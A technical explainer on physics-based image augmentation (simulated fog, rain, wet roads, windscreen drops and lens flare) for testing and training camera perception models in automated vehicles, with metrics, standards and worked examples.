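# Physics-based image augmentation for making camera perception in automated vehicles more robust

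## Camera perception, driving conditions and artificial images

Physics-based image augmentation alters driving photographs to test or further train the perception models of automated vehicles, the neural networks that pick out cars, people and road in camera images. An engineer takes a photograph, usually from a clear day, and computes how the same street would have looked in fog, in rain or with the sun low in front of the lens. The computation uses a model of how light passes through air, water and glass, and physical parameters such as fog density set the strength of the effect.

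Researchers augment images because perception models do well in fair weather but worse in conditions that their training images seldom contain. US regulators have investigated crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility. In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) cite official reports in which perception failures remain a main cause of driver-assistance systems disengaging. Assion and most of the co-authors work at neurocat, a company that develops such augmentations.

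### What the models put out, and how engineers score them

A photograph of a shopping street after rain shows two pedestrians at a crossing, a cyclist, a parked van and shop lights reflected in the asphalt. An object detector turns this photograph into a list of detections, each with the coordinates of a rectangle, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and corrects its coordinates.

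A segmentation model assigns every pixel in an image to a class, such as road, pavement, person, vehicle or sky. The outlines are finer than a detector's rectangles, but a plain segmentation model does not separate objects of the same class, so two overlapping pedestrians form a single patch of "person". Because of the wet asphalt, a detector may draw a box around the cyclist's reflection, and a segmentation model may label part of the road as "vehicle".

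To score a detector, people first mark the real objects by hand. A box from the detector counts as correct (a true positive, TP) if it has the right class and overlaps a hand-drawn box far enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and a common threshold is one half. A box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a box is a false negative (FN). From these counts Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024), in *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, another neurocat report, compute two error rates, the vanishing ratio (VR) and the fabrication ratio (FR):

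$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}, \qquad \mathrm{FR} = \frac{FP}{TP + FP}$$

Suppose a set of foggy images contains 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 55 of them and draws another 30 boxes where nobody stands. The vanishing ratio (VR) is the share of real pedestrians that the detector misses, which is 45/100 = 0.45. The fabrication ratio (FR) is the share of the detector's boxes that contain no pedestrian, which is 30/85, or about 0.35.

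Both ratios depend on how much confidence the engineer demands before a box counts. With a strict threshold the detector fabricates little and misses much. Average precision (AP) sums up performance over all thresholds. It uses recall *r*, the share of real objects found (1 − VR), and precision *p*, the share of boxes that are correct (1 − FR):

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat{p}(r_j)\,(r_j - r_{j-1}), \qquad \mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{AP}_k$$

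Here $r_1$ to $r_m$ are the recalls at the successive thresholds, from the strictest to the loosest, with $r_0 = 0$; $\hat{p}(r)$ is the best precision that the detector reaches at recall *r* or higher; and *K* is the number of classes. Suppose the example has only three thresholds. The strictest gives 36 correct boxes and 4 false ones (recall 0.36, precision 0.90), the middle one gives 48 correct and 12 false (recall 0.48, precision 0.80), and the loosest gives the 55 correct and 30 false from above (recall 0.55, precision 0.65). Recall rises from zero in steps of 0.36, 0.12 and 0.07, so AP = 0.36 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.07 × 0.65, or about 0.47. In a real evaluation, there is a step for every detected box. The mean average precision, mAP, is the average of AP over the *K* classes, such as pedestrians, cars and cyclists.

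AP cannot exceed the highest recall, which is 0.55 in this example. A weakness of the score is that it does not distinguish between missing people and detecting people who are not there, although the first can lead to a collision and the second to needless braking. Another weakness is that mAP gives a pedestrian on the crossing no more weight than one behind a fence.

The usual score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which applies the same overlap measure to pixels. If 1,000 pixels show people and the model labels 900 pixels as "person", 700 of them correctly, the union is 1,200 pixels and the IoU for "person" is 0.58. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. Every class has the same weight, however few pixels it fills, so good values for road, sky and buildings can mask a sharp drop for "person".

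### The operational design domain and triggering conditions

A score in fog matters only if the vehicle is supposed to drive in fog. The maker of an automated driving system therefore states in advance the conditions in which it should work, its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification from the British standards body with the number PAS 1883, sorts these conditions under three headings: scenery (roads, junctions, buildings), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). For the conditions that trouble cameras it offers measures and, in most cases, suggested classes:

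| Condition | Measure | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | mm per hour | light below 2.5; moderate to 7.6; heavy to 50; violent to 100; cloudburst above 100 |
| Snow | visibility to a human observer | light above 1 km; moderate 0.5 to 1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog and mist | distance in metres over which a light beam falls to 5% of its strength | none |
| Light | illuminance in lux; in daytime also the sun's height and its direction from the vehicle | day above 2,000; night below 1; low ambient light between |
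| Road surface | named states | icy, flooded, snow-covered, standing water, wet, mirage, contaminated |

The taxonomy lists wet roads under scenery, separately from rainfall. This separation makes sense for cameras because a wet road keeps reflecting headlights long after the rain has stopped. The taxonomy includes the lights that cause lens flare (the sun, street lamps, oncoming cars) but not the flare itself, which arises inside the camera.

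Engineers can use these measures to set the intensity of simulated fog or rain. For rain, the measured rate only roughly matches conditions at the vehicle. BSI cautions that rainfall varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rate at the vehicle may be well above the average that a rain gauge reports.

An ODD can include quite demanding weather. One of BSI's examples, for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, allows rain up to 10 mm per hour ("heavy" on the scale above), moderate snow, wet surfaces and driving at night, but excludes ice and floods. Conditions can also depend on each other. For example, a system might have a limit of 70 mph when dry and 40 mph in rain.

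The British document contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO's *Road Vehicles*, 2023). BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard. The 2022 draft of ISO 34503 (ISO's *Road Vehicles*, 2022) keeps the three headings and distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will run. According to the draft, no ODD definition will in practice cover all of those conditions.

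Rain inside the ODD becomes a problem only when it coincides with a weakness in the system. The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the confusion, while the system's poor recognition of the sign is a "performance insufficiency". The hazard requires both, so low sun may be a triggering condition for one model and harmless to another.

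This can happen even when no part is broken. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), among other works, distinguishes hardware faults, which it assigns mainly to the older standard ISO 26262, from performance limits that the environment exposes, which it assigns to ISO 21448. Some cases involve both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense behind it.

ISO also distinguishes an element's poor output from hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. If fog makes a detector miss a pedestrian, the standard calls this an "output insufficiency" of one element. It may not lead to hazardous behaviour, because a radar might still report the person. ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can cause the hazardous behaviour. The standard lists injecting such conditions among its test methods. Tests with augmented images mostly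 assess the output of individual elements. They can show that a detector's output gets worse in simulated fog, but a fall in mAP alone does not establish a hazard on the road.

### Why labelled images of bad weather are scarce

More photographs of fog could help a model that fails in fog, but they are scarce even in BDD100K, one of the largest and most varied public driving datasets. It contains 100,000 videos, and about 10,000 of its images have labels for every pixel. Assion and colleagues found fewer than 100 rainy images and fewer than 20 foggy ones among these labelled images. If the rainy images were spread evenly over the fifteen combinations of BSI's five rain classes and three light levels, each combination would have fewer than seven, even before accounting for snow, glare and the state of the road.

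Such small numbers are a problem because engineers need separate images for training, tuning and the final test. Twenty foggy images split three ways are too few to teach a model much or to measure whether it has learned anything. Hammam and colleagues see the main use of augmentation as supplying simulated images for the training set, so that the few real ones can be kept for tuning and testing.

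Collecting more images in conditions such as fog is slow and expensive. Because fog can't be scheduled, a company may have to send its vehicles to a region where it is common, and may lack permission to train on what they record. A fleet's existing recordings may also contain suitable scenes that nobody has noticed. The images must then be labelled, and outlining every object by hand is laborious. Hammam and colleagues estimate that one fully labelled segmentation image requires at least "a few dollars and tens of man-hours", although these two figures are hard to reconcile.

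An augmented image avoids most of this labelling work because it inherits the labels of the original. Assion and colleagues made 35 versions of each of 1,820 labelled BDD100K photographs, 63,700 images in all, without drawing any new outlines. This works as long as the augmentation leaves objects visible. In very dense simulated fog, an inherited label may mark a pedestrian whom no camera could have recorded.

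The scarcity is also uneven. Assion and colleagues acknowledge that BDD100K has many rain and snow images with boxes for object detection. Pixel labels and fog images are in short supply. The argument from scarce data is therefore much stronger for segmentation than for detecting cars in ordinary rain.

Three other datasets are often used in this field. Cityscapes has pixel-labelled street scenes from 50 cities, nearly all in daylight and fair weather, and is a common starting point for augmentation. ACDC has about 4,000 labelled images divided equally among fog, rain, snow and night, each with a fair-weather picture of the same place (Hammam and colleagues give a total of roughly 8,000). It is used mostly for testing. The Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD) has 100,000 images from 14 European countries in varied weather. It has boxes for objects, but pixel labels only for the vehicle's own road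 and its markings.

Real images need checking too, because Hammam and colleagues found that the ZOD images tagged "rainy" showed both downpours and streets still wet after rain. They began to retag some of the images by visible signs such as drops on the windscreen. A test on "real rain" may therefore mix two conditions that are separate in BSI's taxonomy.

### Five kinds of image

Engineers who lack real images of a driving condition can use four substitutes, which differ in how much of a real photograph they keep and in what the engineer can control.

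A **real image** taken in fog captures the true scattering of light, the quirks of the camera and the headlights that drivers have switched on, but the engineer controls almost none of these conditions. Nobody can retake the same photograph in slightly thicker fog, so it is hard to find the density at which a model begins to fail.

**Simple corruption** adds noise, blur or compression to a photograph. Software libraries such as Albumentations do this in a line of code, with an exact setting for the strength, and the scene and its labels stay the same. However, simple corruption does not model weather. Uniform blur affects a pedestrian five metres away and a van at eighty metres equally, whereas fog hides the van first.

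**Physics-based augmentation** restores that link with a depth map, which gives the distance to every pixel, and often a segmentation map, which marks where the road and the sky are. The simulated fog can then thicken with distance, and the wet road can reflect objects standing on it. The street, the people and the camera remain real, and the engineer can vary fog density or the reflectivity of the asphalt one at a time. Errors come from the maps, since another neural network usually estimates the depth for ordinary photographs, and from effects the model leaves out. Assion and colleagues note that a well-known fog method omits the halos around lamps, and they restricted their own augmentations to daytime photographs because night scenes would probably have looked wrong. Pedestrians in simulated rain also carry umbrellas only if they did in the original photograph.

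**Generative editing** uses a learned image model to repaint a photograph as a rainy or foggy scene. The result can look very convincing and may include effects that no one has written an equation for. In 2024, Assion and colleagues objected that common methods of this type give no control over severity and may distort or remove objects, so that the original labels no longer match the image. They were writing about style transfer, an older technique that applies the look of one set of images to another. Some newer generators accept a depth or segmentation map as a guide, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

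**Full rendering** builds the whole scene in a graphics program such as Unreal Engine. The engineer controls every object, lamp and raindrop, and the program produces exact labels automatically, but no part of the picture comes from a real camera. Hammam and colleagues left rendered and generated images out of their experiments because they doubted that such images are realistic enough, or that a model would learn from them. They prefer augmentation because the original photograph is certain to be realistic, so only the added effect needs checking, and several measures of realism are available for that. The argument is sensible, but it comes from a company that offers augmentations and does not replace a direct comparison.

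Simple image corruption is the most useful comparison for judging the physics. If a model improves on real fog after training with simulated fog, part of the gain may come from haze that thickens correctly with distance, and part from training on pale, low-contrast images. Training a second copy of the model on the same photographs with only their contrast reduced would separate the two, since only the difference between the copies' performance on real fog is a gain from the physics.

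## Simulating fog, rain and wet roads

Fog makes distant objects both fainter and paler. Its droplets scatter away part of the light travelling from a van to the camera, and they scatter daylight from all around into the camera's line of sight. Fog augmentations usually describe both effects with one equation, applied to every pixel:

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

*R* is the pixel's colour in the clear photograph and *I* is its colour in the simulated fog. *L* is the colour of the fog, usually a single pale grey for the whole image, and *d* is the distance from the camera to the object in the pixel. The extinction coefficient β sets the density of the fog. Over short distances, light loses a fraction β per metre. The transmittance *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

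Suppose β is 0.01 per metre and a pedestrian in a dark coat stands 100 m away, right in front of a white wall. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the coat has the value 40, the wall 220 and the fog 200. The transmittance is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so the coat brightens to 141 and the wall darkens to 207. Because the fog's own light adds the same amount to both, the difference between them shrinks from 180 to 66, or 37% of its original value. At 20 m, 82% of the contrast would remain.

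*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) converts β into visibility with Koschmieder's law. The law assumes that people can no longer make out an object once its contrast has fallen to 5%, at a distance of −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. With β = 0.01, the visibility is 300 m. BSI's measure for fog is the same quantity and also uses a 5% threshold. If an ODD permits fog down to a visibility of 150 m, the engineer sets β to 3/150 = 0.02. However, the 5% threshold describes human vision, and a detector may lose the pedestrian at a shorter or longer distance.

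The best-known use of the equation is Foggy Cityscapes, in which Sakaridis and colleagues added fog to Cityscapes photographs, using depth computed from the dataset's stereo pairs. Assion and colleagues count 550 labelled images in it. The images lack halos around lamps, an overcast sky and blur that grows with distance. Assion and colleagues add the last two in their own fog recipe for A-BDD, the augmented version of BDD100K. The recipe greys the sky, drains colour from the scene and makes the fog more opaque and the blur stronger with depth. Foggy Cityscapes also assumes that β is the same everywhere, but real fog is patchy, so Halder and colleagues used uneven fog in their own tests.

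### How depth errors become visible

A small relative error ε in the distance changes the transmittance by about βd·e^(−βd)·ε. The change is largest where βd = 1, at a third of the visibility. Closer objects have little fog in front of them, and much farther ones are almost invisible anyway. In the example above, if the depth map places the wall at 120 m instead of 100 m, the transmittance falls from 0.37 to 0.30.

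If every distance in the image is 20% too long, the scene still looks natural, because the image correctly shows fog that is 20% denser than specified. The error matters when someone uses the images to test a visibility limit.

Depth errors that vary from pixel to pixel are visible in the image. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 m away and the wall behind is 100 m away. Depth maps are often imprecise along outlines, so a thin strip of wall may get the pedestrian's distance. Its transmittance is then 0.82 instead of 0.37, which leaves a rim with too little fog around the pedestrian. Real fog produces no such rim, but a detector trained on these images could learn to rely on it. A thin post that the depth map misses gets the wall's distance and fades too much into the background.

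Stereo depth maps also have holes where the software found no matching pixels in the two images. *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields* (von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, 2018) fills these holes with the largest valid distance in the image. This is sensible for the sky, but in a fog augmentation it would turn an unmatched patch of a nearby car door white.

### Falling rain

Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets, and the nearest ones are individually visible. The method of Halder and colleagues takes a photograph, its depth map and a rain rate in millimetres per hour, and separates distant drops from near ones. Drops too far away to fill a pixel contribute only to a veil. With the camera used for KITTI, an older driving dataset, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more at a rain rate of 50 mm per hour.

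The veil follows the fog equation with a transmittance that depends on the rain rate *r*:

$$t_{\mathrm{rain}} = e^{-0.312\, r^{0.67}\, d}$$

Here *d* must be in kilometres; if it were in metres, the formula would make even light rain hide everything more than a few metres away. At 50 mm per hour, the upper limit of BSI's "heavy" class, an object 100 m away keeps 65% of its contrast and the visibility is about 700 m. Rain at this rate therefore reduces contrast less than the fog with β = 0.01. Doubling the rainfall rate raises the extinction by only about 60%.

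A particle simulator computes each near drop's position and falling speed, and where its streak begins and ends in the image. It leaves out drops smaller than 1 mm, which a camera would hardly resolve. The program then picks the streak closest in size from a database by Garg and Nayar, and stretches and rotates it to fit the simulated path. The database holds 20 streaks, each in 10 variants because drops wobble as they fall.

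The brightness of a rain streak depends on the surroundings because a drop acts as a wide-angle lens with a field of view of about 165°. It refracts 94% of the light from that field towards the camera and adds a 6% reflection of the whole environment. A car camera sees only 70° to 100°, so Halder and colleagues extrapolate the missing surroundings from the photograph. When they compared the results with streaks based on full panoramas, the two looked similar, especially in symmetrical scenes. An exact calculation needs a scene with known geometry and light sources. *Learning from Rendering* (2025) uses such a scene, rendering the street with a graphics program that also supplies the depth and light sources for the drops.

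The program blurs the streak according to its distance from the plane of focus, then blends it into the image. How strongly the streak covers the background depends on the exposure time. *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026), a rain simulator for reconstructed driving scenes, approximates the opacity as D/(V·T), where *D* is the drop's diameter, *V* its speed and *T* the exposure time. A 1 mm drop falls at about 3.4 m/s. In an exposure of 5 milliseconds it leaves a streak 1.7 cm long with an opacity of 6%; in 50 milliseconds the streak is ten times as long and its opacity falls to 0.6%. The same rain can therefore look quite different in images from two cameras with different exposure times, and an augmentation that ignores exposure will be wrong for at least one of them.

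Finally, Halder and colleagues scale the image back to its original average brightness, because a camera's automatic exposure largely compensates when rain clouds darken a street.

### What the rain rate means

Being able to set a rate in millimetres per hour is the main advantage of this approach over painted-on streaks, but the number is only as good as the drop statistics behind it. Halder and colleagues rely on measurements from Ottawa and note that drop sizes vary with the climate. Wang and colleagues fit theirs to RainSense, a set of rain measurements, and publish the number and sizes of the drops for three rates. From such figures anyone can recompute how much water falls:

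$$r = 0.0036 \cdot N \cdot \frac{\pi}{6} \cdot \overline{D^3 V}$$

*N* is the number of drops per cubic metre, *D* is in millimetres, *V* is in metres per second, and the bar denotes the average over all drops. For the nominal rates of 1.2, 8.5 and 12.0 mm per hour, the published values give about 0.8, 6.6 and 11.0. The differences are modest, but they move the middle setting from BSI's "heavy" class to "moderate".

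In *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, Volk, Müller and colleagues compared another rain model with real rain. They filmed a scene in rain of 52 mm per hour and again just after the rain had stopped, then added simulated rain to the dry pictures. They counted how many of the 20 most distinctive corners in each frame a standard algorithm could match with a dry reference image. The average was 16.27 for the dry pictures, 15.71 in real rain, 15.57 in simulated rain of 40 mm per hour and 13.86 in simulated rain of 70 mm per hour. The simulation therefore seems roughly right, perhaps a little too strong. But real rain lowered the average by only about half a corner, measured over seven frames, which is a weak basis for calibration.

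In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), an extended version of the 2019 work, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues acknowledge that their physical model produces streaks and haze but no clouds, wet surfaces or reflections, so the result may not look like a rainy day. Their hybrid method first uses a generative network to give the photograph an overall rainy look, then adds the physically simulated rain. The rain rate still controls the streaks and haze, but not how wet the street looks.

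In *Physics-Based Simulation Solutions for Testing Performance of Sensors and Perception Algorithm*, Ozarkar, Gely and Zhou (2022) used fluid dynamics to simulate rain and found that other vehicles intensify it enough to degrade camera performance further. The pipelines that work on single photographs do not model this effect.

### Drops on the windscreen

Von Bernuth and colleagues simulated drops on the windscreen because, in their trials, falling rain disturbed object detection only when it was extremely violent. A drop on the windscreen stays in place for many frames and can completely cover a distant pedestrian.

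The program models each drop as a piece of a sphere cut off by the windscreen. Water meets the glass at an angle of about 87°, so the drop is almost a hemisphere. Its height is tan(87°/2), or about 0.95, times the radius of its base. (The paper prints the diameter instead of the radius, which would make the drops twice as tall.) The program sends a ray from the camera through every pixel that a drop covers and bends it by Snell's law where it enters the water and again where it leaves. Some rays near the top of the drop undergo total internal reflection and hit the road, which explains the dark upper edge of real drops.

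Von Bernuth and colleagues use the depth map to turn the photograph into a cloud of up to two million coloured points, and give each ray the colour of the point nearest to it. Depth edges cause errors here too, because a ray that narrowly misses a traffic sign may pass closer to the sign than to any of the widely spaced points of the sky behind it, and so pick up the sign's colour. Dividing each point's deviation from the ray by the point's distance reduces the resulting frayed edges but doesn't remove them. A blur then puts the drops out of focus.

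The depth map should make little visible difference to how a drop is rendered. A drop 3 mm wide and 30 cm from the camera fills about half a degree of the image and compresses a wide view of the street into it. Even if the drop sits 20 cm to the side of the camera, the direction to an object 10 m away differs by only about one degree between the drop and the camera, which is too little to notice inside the drop. A much simpler model should therefore be enough for most purposes. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019), for example, uses a small lookup table to determine how far to displace each pixel under the drop and needs no depth.

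Neither method has data for the part of the street outside the frame. A nearest-point search always returns a colour, so a ray that leaves the photographed area takes its colour from the image border.

Because wipers clear drops from the windscreen, the rain rate does not determine how many are on the glass. Volk and colleagues simulate both falling rain and drops on the windscreen. At any rain rate, they choose a random number of drops between 1,000 and 2,000 for the whole windscreen, but they increase the average drop size as the rate rises.

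### Wet roads as mirrors

A camera 1.4 m above a flat, wet road records reflections as if a second camera were looking up from 1.4 m below the surface. For a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 10 m away, the reflection starts at the feet and extends towards the camera. The head's reflection appears on the road 10 × 1.4/(1.4 + 1.7), or about 4.5 m, ahead of the camera.

Placing reflections correctly on a wet road requires a depth map. If the camera is 1.4 m above the road, a point at height *h* and distance *D* appears (h − 1.4)/D above the horizon in the direct view and (h + 1.4)/D below it in the reflection. Flipping the upper half of the photograph over the horizon ignores this difference of 2.8/D, which hardly matters for a building 100 m away but is about 16° for a pedestrian 10 m away.

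*RainyGS* (Dai, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to render reflections on wet roads, called screen-space reflection. For each wet pixel, the program recovers the position of the surface and the direction it faces. It then computes the reflected ray, projects it onto the image and follows it pixel by pixel, comparing the ray's depth with the depth map at each step. Once the ray lies just behind a visible surface, the program takes that surface as the one reflected in the road and copies its colour.

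How bright the reflection looks depends on the angle. The Fresnel equations give the reflected share *F* for unpolarised light that meets water at an angle θ from the vertical:

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{\cos\theta - n\cos\theta'}{\cos\theta + n\cos\theta'}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{n\cos\theta - \cos\theta'}{n\cos\theta + \cos\theta'}\right)^2\right], \qquad \sin\theta = n\sin\theta'$$

Here *n* = 1.33 is the refractive index of water and θ′ the angle of the ray inside it. Many programs, including that of Dai and colleagues, replace this with Schlick's approximation, F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − cos θ)⁵, where F₀ is the reflected share seen from straight above. For a camera 1.4 m up, still water reflects:

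| Distance ahead | Angle from vertical | Fresnel | Schlick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (straight down) | 0° | 2% | 2% |
| 5 m | 74° | 20% | 22% |
| 8 m | 80° | 35% | 40% |
| 16 m | 85° | 58% | 64% |
| 40 m | 88° | 80% | 84% |

The asphalt under a puddle is visible from directly above, but from a driver's seat 16 m away the puddle mostly reflects its surroundings. Schlick's formula overestimates this reflection by a few percentage points, which is probably less than the uncertainty about how wet the road is. Using one fixed reflectivity for the whole road is less accurate, because it gives too much reflection near the car or too little farther away.

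These values hold for smooth water. On a damp road, stones stick out of the water film and tilt its surface in all directions, and a tilt of 1° turns the reflected ray by 2°. At such shallow angles, this smears reflections mainly vertically, so a lamp becomes a long streak. Assion and colleagues set reflection strength and ground roughness separately. Dai and colleagues instead simulate how ripples from falling drops bend the reflected outlines in standing water.

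Between the reflections, wet asphalt is darker than dry asphalt because the water film traps light. Nearly half of the light the asphalt reflects upwards bounces off the underside of the water surface and returns to the asphalt, which absorbs most of it. If dry asphalt reflects 10% of the daylight, an ideal film lowers this to about 5%. Dai and colleagues only multiply the ground's brightness by 1 − F. Five metres ahead, this removes a fifth of the brightness instead of half, so the asphalt near the car stays too bright.

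### Where the puddles lie

To add puddles, the augmentation also needs a mask that marks where the water stands. Assion and colleagues generate one from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that produces plausibly shaped blotches. They use the segmentation map to keep the blotches on the road and the depth map to make them lie flat in perspective. The pattern does not depend on the shape of the road, so a puddle may appear on the crown of the road rather than in the gutter. An error in the segmentation map can also put water on a pavement or a car bonnet.

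The rain and fog recipes of A-BDD combine these parts as follows, each at five levels:

| Subset | What it adds | Maps or models it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast | weaker colours, grey sky | segmentation |
| Dense fog | overcast, fog and blur | segmentation, depth |
| Rain streaks | overcast, falling drops | segmentation, particle system |
| Wet street and lens droplets | overcast, road reflections; drops on the lens at the two highest levels | segmentation, depth |
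| Puddles | overcast, reflections inside the mask | segmentation, depth, noise pattern |
| Rain composition | overcast and a mixture of rain effects | as for its parts |

In the wet-street subset, the fourth severity level introduces drops on the lens, so a model that suddenly gets worse between levels three and four may be failing because of the drops rather than the road. Every recipe includes the overcast effect, which is also available on its own, so images with only that effect can serve as a baseline without fog, drops or reflections. The overcast effect is crude because it weakens the colours and turns the sky grey but leaves the hard shadows that the sun cast in the original photograph.

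### Surfaces the photograph does not show

The imaginary camera below the road would capture surfaces that are missing from a single photograph, such as the underside of a van, the lower face of an awning, or a lit sign just above the frame. When a mirrored ray leaves the image, the program has to fill in an estimated colour or omit the reflection. Dai and colleagues use a separate picture of the surroundings for such rays, but their method cannot mirror objects hidden behind others. Missing reflections weaken tests for false detections, because bright signs and headlights just outside the frame may be what causes such errors on a wet night.

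Several recent methods therefore add weather to a 3D reconstruction of the street instead of to a single picture. Most use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids and adjusts them until they reproduce many photographs taken from different positions. The reconstruction supplies depth for any viewpoint, and the weather stays consistent from one frame to the next. *WeatherCity* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same fog equation as above, using depth from the reconstruction, which lidar measurements help to correct. It adds raindrops and snowflakes as more ellipsoids, so a parked van hides the drops behind it without any extra rule.

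Dai and colleagues achieve their largest improvement with puddles. They derive a height map of the ground from the reconstruction, add the volume of every drop that lands, and simulate the flow with the shallow-water equations, a standard model for thin layers of liquid. Water then gathers in actual hollows, and drops that hit a roof never reach the street. Where the reconstruction is poor, the ground has false bumps, and puddles form where there would be none in reality.

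Hidden surfaces remain a problem even here. A reconstruction may well contain the side of a van that only an earlier frame showed, but screen-space reflection uses only the current view. Dai and colleagues also tried full ray tracing through the ellipsoids. This could find such surfaces, although no method can reconstruct those the recording vehicle never captured. Ray tracing took 1.9 seconds per frame instead of 0.03 and made little visible difference in their garden scene, but a street full of parked cars would be a harder test.

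*muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula from highway engineering to calculate the depth of the water film on the road from the rain rate, the road's texture and slope, and the distance the water has to drain. This depth determines both how the road looks and how well the tyres grip, so a braking car in the simulated video slides farther and pitches differently on a wet road. Grip is irrelevant for single images, but it matters when a simulator lets the driving system react. The formula assumes that rainfall and drainage are in balance, so the film vanishes when the rain stops. It therefore cannot represent a street that is still wet after a shower, which BSI lists separately from rainfall.

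These newer systems still use physics for only part of the image. Wang and colleagues compute drops and haze from the rain rate, but they add the wet road and grey light with a generative model, fine-tuned on a dataset of 322 images, that does not take the rain rate into account. Wu and colleagues use a text-guided image editor for the background, and Chen and colleagues use another weather-editing system for the general atmosphere. Such models can also alter the scene. When Wang and colleagues used a commercial image generator to add rain to three camera views of the same street, it gave a pedestrian an umbrella in only one view.

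## Simulating lens flare, sun glare and night

Fog, rain and wet roads change light before it reaches the camera, while lens flare, blur and noise arise in the camera itself. Night involves both kinds of effect, because lamps replace the sun as the light source and the sensor receives very little light. An augmentation therefore has to apply each effect at the point where it occurs between the scene and the stored image.

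### From the street to the stored pixel

| Stage | What happens | Effects that enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Street | sun, sky and lamps light the surfaces | shadows, night lighting, fog, wet roads |
| Windscreen and lens | glass bends the light towards the sensor | cracks, distortion, blur, colour fringes, flare |
| Sensor | each pixel collects photons during the exposure | motion blur, noise, clipping |
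| Processing | software fills in and balances the colours, applies a gamma curve and stores values from 0 to 255 | colour casts, amplified noise |

Light from different sources adds up until it reaches the sensor, so two lamps together deliver the sum of what each delivers alone. Pixel values do not add this way because of clipping and gamma. A pixel holds only a limited charge, so a headlight gets the value 255 whether it is just bright enough to saturate the pixel or a thousand times brighter. The gamma curve then makes the stored value roughly proportional to the light raised to the power 1/2.2. This reserves more of the 256 values for dark tones, but doubling the light no longer doubles the value.

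Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, apply five camera effects in the order of this chain. They scale and shift the colour channels against each other to produce fringes, blur the image with a Gaussian filter, change the exposure, add noise, and shift the colours. They change the exposure by moving each pixel value along an S-shaped curve. A pixel at 255 stays there even if they lower the exposure, because the image doesn't record that spot's actual brightness.

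Clipping also makes the simulated blur of bright lamps inaccurate. Suppose a lamp fills one pixel and is 1,000 times brighter than the clipping level. If blur spreads its light evenly over 25 pixels, each receives 40 times the clipping level, and a real camera stores a white patch. A filter that averages stored values starts with a lamp pixel of only 255 and gives each pixel 255/25, or about 10, so the lamp almost disappears.

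Carlson and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 2,975 images from Virtual KITTI, a computer-rendered counterpart of KITTI, and tested it on real KITTI photographs. Adding all five effects to the training images raised the AP for cars from 54.6% to 61.9%, and colour fringes alone raised it to 61.1%. When the training images were real photographs from Cityscapes, all five effects raised AP only from 62.7% to 64.9%, and blur or exposure alone slightly lowered it. The gain was smaller because real photographs already contain some of the camera effects that rendered images lack.

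### Scattering flare

Dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture scatter a little of every lamp's light, creating a flare that surrounds the lamp and moves with it. *Flare7K++* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides this scattering flare into glare (a smooth glow), shimmer (short rays around the lamp) and streaks (long bright lines caused by oily smears or abrasion on the front glass).

Wu, He and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal*, compute scattering flare with wave optics. They start from a picture of the aperture, the opening through which light enters the lens. In this aperture function *A*, clear glass has the value 1 and dirt has lower values, down to 0. A phase φ describes the lamp's direction and how far it is out of focus. Together they form the pupil function *P*, and the squared magnitude of its Fourier transform is the point spread function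 (PSF), the image of a single point of light:

$$P_\lambda(u,v) = A(u,v)\,e^{i\phi_\lambda(u,v)}, \qquad \mathrm{PSF}_\lambda = \left|\mathcal{F}\{P_\lambda\}\right|^2$$

Here *u* and *v* are positions in the aperture and λ is the wavelength. The Fourier transform adds up the small waves that every point of the aperture sends to each pixel, which reinforce or cancel each other depending on how far they have travelled. A clean round aperture concentrates nearly all the light in a tiny disc. A scratch of width *w* spreads some of it at right angles to the scratch, over an angle of roughly λ/w. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, that is about 1.6° for a scratch 20 micrometres wide and 6.3° for one of 5 micrometres. Finer scratches therefore produce longer, though fainter, streaks. Red light spreads farther than blue, which colours the flare.

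Wu, He and colleagues generated 125 dirty apertures for their dataset, each with about 30 dots and 30 jagged lines. They computed the PSF at 73 wavelengths and combined the results into red, green and blue values, which gave 2,000 flare images. The simulation uses physics to calculate how a given piece of dirt scatters light, but the amount of dirt is a guess because the dots and lines are random and not based on measurements of used lenses or windscreens.

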